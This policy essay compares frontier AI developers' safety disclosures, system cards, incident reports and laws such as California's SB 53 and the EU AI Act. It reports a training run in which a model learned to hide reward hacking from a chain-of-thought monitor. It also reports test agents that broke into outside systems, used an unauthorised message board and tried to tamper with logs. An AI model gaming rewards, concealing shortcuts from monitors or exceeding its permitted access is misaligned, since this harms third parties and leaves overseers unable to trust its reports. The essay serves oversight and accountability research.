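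Companies describe risk levels in similar terms, but their labels aren't interchangeable. If a model made it much easier for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon, Microsoft would call the risk critical. OpenAI would probably call it high, because it reserves "critical" for models that help experts create dangerous new threats, or that can do the whole job with laboratory equipment and no human help. So a reader who sees "high" in one company's system card and "critical" in another's can't conclude that the second model is more dangerous.

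The choice of baseline also affects the result. OpenAI measures how much a model helps compared with the tools of 2021, while Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Suppose that novices pass a test of laboratory skills 10% of the time with 2021 tools, 25% with the chatbots already on the market and 30% with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only five over existing chatbots. Two companies using different baselines could therefore run the same test on the same model and honestly disagree about whether it had crossed a risk threshold.

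xAI's use of numbers avoids some of this vagueness. An outsider can check a benchmark score, whereas "meaningful" is a matter of opinion. But a benchmark may be a poor guide to what someone could do in a real laboratory, and xAI describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize". Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds on the grounds that the science of assessing these risks is young and a company needs flexibility. That is reasonable, but the flexibility also makes it hard for anyone outside to show that Microsoft has broken its promise.

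### Promises to stop and freedom to revise

Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches its high threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards during development at the critical level. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. METR credits all three with setting conditions for halting a release, but Meta's promise would be by far the hardest to keep without outsiders noticing.

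All 12 companies have a process for changing their frameworks, so any of them can withdraw a promise to stop. Anthropic is the clearest example. METR's table lists version 2.2 of its framework as having conditions for halting both release and development. According to the advocate Nathan Calvin, version 3 dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers both Calvin's criticisms and Amodei's reply.

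Developers can also change their thresholds. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updates to two thresholds since the previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic deserves some credit for listing the changes where readers can find them, but anyone comparing one year's risk assessment with the next has to check whether the company used the same thresholds in both.

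Outside review is the vaguest of the common elements. In 2024 the first three companies said only that they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards, and METR's table counts internal and outside oversight together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a later pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four companies took part and are Forum members. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI did not take part, although Amazon and Microsoft are also members, so here too the companies' practices do not divide neatly by membership.

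### When system cards appear

A company can use a system card to show that it followed its framework for a particular model. In 2025 the developers differed most in when they published their cards.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Gemini's head of product told a reporter on 3 April that Google considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release.

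Google's card was six pages long. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its information on safety tests "meager", Fortune reported. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report later. The first version didn't mention outside testing. Twelve days later, Google added that third parties had tested the model, but didn't identify them.

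OpenAI made a similar argument that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it didn't consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. Both companies had promised to publish safety information, and both relied on labels they had applied themselves, which don't affect what a model can do once people have it.

| Company and model | When safety results appeared | Results on severe risks | Outside testing |
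|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | At release | 36 pages | Two pages |
| OpenAI, o3 | At release | Yes | Disclosed |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | About three weeks later | Brief | Mentioned later, testers not named |
| xAI, Grok 4 | About six weeks later | Biology, chemistry and cyber | Cyber |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No technical report | None at release | None disclosed |

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' tests for dangerous capabilities in July and counted 122 pages in Claude 4's system card and six in Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Length is a crude measure, but it would be hard to describe several kinds of test, their results and their limits in six pages. Even in Anthropic's card, the institute found only two pages on outside evaluations.

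xAI was later than Google but franker about some of its results. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it reported that the model's biology capabilities were well above those of human experts and called this its area of highest concern. It did not test the model on radiological or nuclear weapons, because it considered existing controls on those weapons strong. Yet METR lists both among the risks that xAI's framework covers. The framework and the card can each look complete until someone reads them together.

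Forum membership explains little of this record. Two founders published at release, a third published late, and Meta published no technical report. xAI is not a Forum member, and its record fell between Google's and Meta's.

### Google's cards since 2025

Google has changed the most since then. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It has sections on weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, each with a passage on independent outside testing. Loss of control takes up about 30 pages.

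This is a change of substance as well as length, since most of this material could not have fit in the six-page card. Outside testing has also gone from an afterthought to a regular heading in 18 months. But as recently as Gemini 3, in late 2025, Mowshowitz complained that Google still hadn't named its outside testers, so readers could not ask them whether they agreed with Google's account.

The Argon report closely follows the structure of Google's safety framework. For each danger, Google describes the threat, compares the model with the relevant threshold and draws a conclusion, which makes a skipped step easier to notice. But Google sets its own thresholds, so readers can check Google against its framework more easily than they can compare it with Anthropic or OpenAI.

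The timing of Google's safety disclosure is harder to judge. On 1 October, *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) reported on the model. On 13 October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's safety work. This twelve-day gap is shorter than the delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a company can announce a model before releasing it, so these dates alone don't show that the safety information was late.

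A system card can also miss things because no test for them exists yet. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Outsiders didn't know this when the model came out because the benchmark to measure it didn't exist. Cards written only at release will always have such gaps, and an index that checks cards at release won't find them.

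### A training mistake no index asked about

The Argon report also describes a training run that went wrong. Developers often use a model's chain of thought to catch reward hacking, where the model earns a good grade by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model might rewrite a test so that its faulty program passes. A monitor can spot this if the model mentions it in its chain of thought.

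In the run that Google describes, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the chain of thought as well as to the work. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts. Cheng quotes the results:

- Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.
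- The share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the second figure tracks the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The number that a monitor couldn't see in the chain of thought would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone who looked only at the falling number of hacking terms would have thought the model was improving.

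Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was computed without the chain of thought. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the drop. Google used a small existing run that was not part of any production model, so the numbers may not apply to Gemini.

None of the 100 questions in the Transparency Index covers mistakes in training, so disclosing this one did not improve Google's place in any ranking. Giving rivals a useful warning for free is consistent with proprietary-cost theory if disclosure does Google little competitive harm and Google benefits when others avoid the mistake. Google could also use the case to support its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

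Anthropic disclosed related mistakes two months earlier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several, including exposing chains of thought to grading pressure, training on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and giving unmonitored agents access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz found some of these facts alarming and noted that Anthropic did not have to reveal them.

Two rivals have therefore published accounts of the same kind of error within a few months of each other. This is convergence in substance on a subject that had no template. The example covers only two companies, but it weakens the idea that developers converge only on what outsiders count.

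### When models entered real systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers were embarrassed because models they were testing for cybersecurity skills had got into real computer systems belonging to other people. These episodes were similar and came at about the same time, so they allow a better comparison of how companies disclose than routine documents do.

OpenAI's case was the first to become public, and the victim revealed it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that someone had gained access to its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. It recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, dated from 9 to 13 July, TechSpot reports, so its announcement came three days after the attack ended. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, that the agent was its own, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office.

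OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. It disclosed that an internal team had noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI had detected problems.

Anthropic was the first to report three of its own cases, on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, explains that the company found them by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January, and some other tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The public therefore learned of the fourth incident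 at least six months after it happened.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million. Its own model, Claude, reviewed those and found no other cases as serious as the four. Few companies in any industry publish how many records they searched for their own mistakes. Knowing the size of the search helps readers judge how much weight to give the statement that there were no other cases this serious.

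Anthropic also changed its explanation. It had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, but Mowshowitz says it later walked that letter back. In its September assessment, Anthropic accepted that the setup was at fault but also judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The basic facts changed little between July and September, but the second account was more useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the models.

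A government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, revealed a fifth case on 4 August, when it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) 80 days later, on 23 October, the same day the institute released a further report.

CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had also confirmed an incident, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. All four developers had thus acknowledged at least one case within about ten weeks of OpenAI's admission.

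| Case | Who revealed it | Developer's fuller account | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic, three cases | Anthropic, 30 July | 9 September | Transcripts gathered for METR |
| Anthropic, January | Anthropic, by 9 September | 9 September | Found while preparing material for METR |
| Anthropic, UK test | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | 23 October | The institute ran the test and wrote its own reports |

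Outsiders first revealed OpenAI's case and the UK test, while Anthropic revealed its other four cases itself. OpenAI could hardly have kept its case secret once Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and Anthropic did not control what the UK institute published. Anthropic's announcement of 30 July is the best evidence of voluntary disclosure, though the company had good reason to expect questions after what had happened to OpenAI.

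We can infer little from the lack of announcements by other developers. Anthropic found its own cases only after a large search, and missed one the first time. A company that has reported nothing may have had no incidents, or it may not have looked. Because outsiders can't tell which, Dye's theory predicts that silence will persist. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Andy Kim raised much the same worry at a hearing on 30 September, saying that many incidents may never become public.

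### Who can investigate

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually detailed. It reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR took no payment, and apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

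However, the researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. Outsiders would learn the most about how OpenAI runs its tests from these subjects. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate hearing that the agents had tried to interfere with logs. Investigators who rely on a company's records may therefore miss things even when the company cooperates fully.

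Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records. He said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to the September hearing.

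According to The Decoder, METR would like companies to systematically log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Standard logs would make developers' records much easier to compare. They would also reduce doubt about whether a company had looked for incidents, but only if outsiders could see that the log existed.

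### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, shows how much can depend on what a company leaves out. The public version is long and includes an appendix of at least eight pages on how Anthropic monitors its internal use of AI.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had access to the internal version of the report. On balance they agreed that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence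 suggested.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, since an account of how monitoring failed could help someone evade it. But a member of the public who read every page would still have formed too favourable a view, and an index would have given Anthropic full credit for describing its monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor wording changes and clarifications but did not change their conclusions. Anthropic's willingness to allow publication on these terms suggests that it wanted more than good publicity.

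METR had much more access for a second assessment, published on 5 November, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is nearly a textbook example of proprietary cost. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

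On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic set that threshold itself, and readers can't settle the disagreement over whether the models crossed it without evidence that Anthropic considers too valuable to publish.

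| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal report and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What readers have to trust | METR's reading of one document | METR's reading of evidence they can't see |

There seems to be a trade-off between what outsiders can see and what they can publish, at least on subjects that rivals care about. The more they see, the more reason a company has to control what they publish. Nuclear operators solved this problem by keeping INPO's ratings confidential. METR's arrangement is more open, since METR can tell the public that redactions were made and whether they affected its findings.

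Google's Argon report covers the same question. Its first finding is that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and its second is that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. Two Forum founders now write about automated research in similarly structured documents, which no reader or regulator could have expected in 2023. But their thresholds differ, and Anthropic's most informative evidence is private. The documents have converged more in format than in substance, especially where the facts would be most useful to a competitor.

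## Whether legal duties change what developers disclose

By December 2026, California, New York and the European Union had all passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose information about their models. Comparing disclosures before and after these laws helps test whether competition and industry bodies were already producing a common baseline. If they were, the laws should add little. So far, the laws have changed public disclosure less than one might expect, partly because legislators copied what leading companies already did and partly because much of the required information goes only to a regulator.

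### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the full text. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Amendments then brought it closer to California's law and set a start date of 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025.

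| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies covered** | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations to train, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Much the same group | Any developer that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| **Public** | Safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | Safety framework and similar information on new models | Summary of training data |
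| **Regulator only** | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Technical documentation, risk assessments and incident reports |
| **Deadline for incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on severity |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
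| **Position in December 2026** | In force | Starts in January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

Companies that sign the Code of Practice send their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce a systemic risk. A company can therefore follow the Code closely without the public learning much.

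*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. All nine include a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The US bills that went furthest beyond industry practice failed, while the more modest ones became law. California, for example, added compulsory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed them. New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act, though Illinois kept one in SB 315, which it enacted in 2026.

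The laws are hard to treat as coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, because where company practice on safety frameworks matches the law, the companies may have influenced the law rather than the other way around. In 2025, Anthropic published model rules intended for legislators.

### California's first year

All six Forum members and xAI had published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the law provides little evidence that legal duties make companies publish them. The legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that developers were already publishing frameworks, but said their reporting was not consistent or sufficient.

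The law also does not cover most of the companies that had no framework. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in mid-2026, and both probably fell below the revenue threshold. DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen below the compute threshold. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a thirtieth of California's threshold.

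The duty to publish a transparency report is more demanding, because a developer must do so by the day it releases the model. Google, xAI and Meta would have missed that deadline with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Llama 4 if SB 53 had been in force in 2025 and those models had exceeded its threshold. Comparing release dates with report dates for 2026 would be the best available test of the law, but nobody seems to have done it.

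A report can disclose fairly little and still comply. Every frontier developer must give a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and output types, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Neither list covers training data, computing power, energy or the number of users. A company could therefore comply fully and earn none of the Transparency Index's 34 upstream points.

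The rules on frameworks are similarly loose. A large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, such as thresholds, the security of model weights and internal use of its models, but it decides how strict to be. One of the ten is how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so lawyers for the Forum's members may now take its guidance more seriously.

Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. It put the document on a web portal from which readers could not easily download or copy it, although the law requires developers to publish their frameworks "clearly and conspicuously". The separate document may also limit which of Anthropic's promises the state can enforce. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a cautious company has a reason to leave ambitious promises out. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes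 the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. This is one improvement over voluntary disclosure, though no index measures it. Grossman's argument for unravelling assumed that sellers can't lie, and this rule brings the market a little closer to that assumption.

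The law did much less to change what developers disclose about incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face. The law's definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow to include it. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

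Even when an incident qualifies, the report goes to California's Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of anonymised and combined information, so readers will learn roughly how many incidents there were but not which developers had them.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list basic questions about applying SB 53 that were still open a year after it passed, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They defend the law as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but think California must do more to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Singer also helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*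 (2025), the source of the phrase "trust but verify". One of the Carnegie report's contributors has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, so they know the law well but have a stake in it.

According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), state officials recommended on 18 November 2026 that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. They also proposed compulsory outside testing and wider incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom had already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The recommendations are not law, but they suggest that state officials no longer think company-written standards are enough.

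No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 for failing to publish a document. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards rather than a failure to disclose information.

### Training data in Europe and California

The AI Act's training-data summary is a better test of whether legal duties change disclosure, because most developers had disclosed so little about their training data beforehand. The European Commission's template requires developers to name the main public datasets they used and the internet domains that supplied the most text or images, up to the top 10% of those they scraped. They must also state whether they trained on users' data or synthetic data. OpenAI's answer to the Index about o3, which earned no point, would not meet these requirements.

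The template requires less detail elsewhere. A developer must state whether it licensed data from rights holders, but need not name them. It reports the amount of text only as one of three broad bands, the highest starting at 10 trillion tokens. IBM's Granite, with 12 trillion tokens, would fall in the same band as a model with 40 trillion. IBM's voluntary disclosures to the Index are fuller than the law requires.

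It is also too early to judge the effect. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, which include every model in the 2025 Index. No systematic comparison of the summaries for newer models seems to exist. The little evidence from 2026 is not encouraging, since Islam and Zaman found that DeepSeek disclosed less about its 2026 model than about its first releases.

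The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but doesn't appear to have announced any fines. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but not those for general-purpose models.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation about their training data. The law applies to systems released since 2022, so it covers many models that are still exempt in Europe, but it requires only a high-level summary. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

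### The gap between signatories and other companies

Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher in the 2025 Index than those that hadn't. The Code came too late to explain this difference. The Index covers flagship models from May 2025, but the Commission did not publish the Code until 10 July, midway through the scoring, and companies signed it around the end of that month. By then, they had already made most of the relevant disclosures or decided not to.

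The kind of information disclosed also suggests that the Code doesn't explain the gap. Most of the gap comes from downstream questions, such as those about usage policies, while the Code mainly covers documentation, copyright and severe risks. Drafts of the Code had been public since November 2024 and may have influenced a few answers, but that could hardly account for 11 points.

The size of the gap depends heavily on one or two companies. Eight signatories averaged 45.0 and the other five companies averaged 33.8, but this counts xAI as a signatory, although it signed only the chapter on safety and security.

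| Companies counted as signatories | Signatories | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, including xAI | 45.0 | 33.8 | 11.2 |
| Seven, with xAI among the others | 49.4 | 30.5 | 18.9 |
| Eight, but leaving IBM out | 37.9 | 33.8 | 4.1 |

Changes in scores over time are also weak evidence that signing the Code protected companies from a decline. The seven full signatories were all in the 2024 edition, and their average fell only from 51.9 to 49.4, while the average for AI21 Labs and Meta, the two non-signatories in both editions, fell from 67.5 to 48.5. But Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, three months before the Code was finished.

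Google's safety framework offers better evidence that the Code affects what companies publish. The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In September 2025, about two months after the Code came out, Google added harmful manipulation to its framework. In April of that year, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, so the industry was not already converging on the subject.

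Google may have had its own reasons, since its researchers had studied manipulation for some time. Still, the timing and the close match in subject make some influence likely. Google's Argon report also covers manipulation, so the change has lasted.

### What a compute threshold covers

SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer. If so, the law may not cover many of the models that legislators had in mind.

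SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, an Anthropic employee clarified that the company's compute figure also includes training after the first stage. The two definitions therefore seem to match fairly well, and Anthropic can't be under the law's threshold merely because it left out reinforcement learning.

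Anthropic itself is probably still covered. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, even one model above the threshold, and Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same post, guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceed 10²⁶ operations and that several versions of the smaller Opus do not.

SB 53's main duties apply to frontier models, not to everything a frontier developer makes. On a literal reading, Anthropic could release a model below the frontier threshold without a transparency report and would not have to apply its legally required framework to that model. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but doesn't require it.

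How a developer builds a new version of a model could also change whether the law covers it, even though customers might not be able to tell the alternatives apart. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, so the model is exempt. If the company then improves that model with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the new version is covered. If it instead returns to the base model and refines it with 3.5 × 10²⁵, the total is 9.5 × 10²⁵ and the new version is exempt.

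It is also unclear how to count the computing power that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. The AI Act's preamble includes it, while SB 53 doesn't mention it. A developer that relies heavily on data from an older model could therefore report quite different computing totals in the EU and California.

A company's duties under SB 53 depend partly on how much compute it used to train its models, but the law doesn't require developers to publish that figure, and most choose not to. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell which models the law covers or whether a missing report is a violation.

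Anthropic publishes system cards for its main models. Kaplan's statement implies that at least some of these cards were voluntary even after SB 53 took effect, which weakens the case that the law caused Anthropic to publish them.

The EU is less exposed to this problem. Its threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of California's, and the Commission can designate smaller models that it considers dangerous enough. The Commission's guidelines treat most models above 10²³ operations as general-purpose, so even Granite 3.0, at 5.66 × 10²³, is large enough to need a training-data summary.

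California can't adjust its threshold as easily. Late amendments removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers, according to a California Assembly analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

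On 30 November David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, warned that lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, as proposed, would raise costs for smaller developers and help richer rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his estimate that leading models would need roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the proposed cut-off. Anthropic's statement four days after his warning suggests the gap is much smaller, at least for most Claude models.

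A law could avoid the problem by covering companies based on their spending. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would apply to any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The foundation worries that developers will face a dozen definitions if every state writes its own, and would prefer shared national and international standards.

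### Arguments for and against compulsion

The main argument for a mandate is that it sets a minimum level of disclosure. Voluntary disclosure depends on who runs a company at the time, and no rule stopped Meta from disclosing less about Llama 4. John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

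Mandates can also make disclosures comparable, but only if they specify a format. The EU's training-data template specifies one. SB 53 lets each company choose its own, so readers still have to compare thresholds that are worded differently.

A minimum disclosure requirement is useful only if violating it has serious consequences. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.002% of revenue, while the AI Act's would be $1.5 billion, or 3%. California may be relying more on the embarrassment of a lawsuit than on the fine. That might deter a well-known company, but probably not one that already tolerates bad publicity.

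Companies haven't obviously cut their disclosures back to the legal minimum, as critics worry they will. In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of its pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training, going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own figures, remarking that labs rarely share such data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. SB 53 doesn't require any of these disclosures. However, both companies are asking for tighter rules on AI, so their behaviour may not predict what a more reluctant developer would do.

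Minimal compliance is a more immediate risk. If a law punishes companies for breaking their promises but lets them choose what to promise, vague promises are the safest. Outside audits would help show whether a company did what it described, but they can't make a weak promise stronger. California's proposal for state-written standards addresses this problem more directly, but it could write into law a test that soon becomes outdated.

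Transparency may also be too slow for an emergency. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that a federal law would need to let officials act quickly once they learned of an imminent catastrophe. This is a reason to add powers while keeping disclosure, since officials can respond only to dangers they know about.

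Companies reasonably fear that mandatory disclosure will expose secrets. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Marked redactions could be valuable because outsiders at least learn that the information exists. This removes the doubt that, in Dye's theory, allows companies to withhold information.

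Congress has yet to settle whether a federal law would replace the state ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, released in November 2026, would set a federal floor, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic has also drafted a bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI and asked Congress to override burdensome state laws. If Congress did so with a weaker standard, states could not require more disclosure than federal law does, though companies could still choose to publish more.
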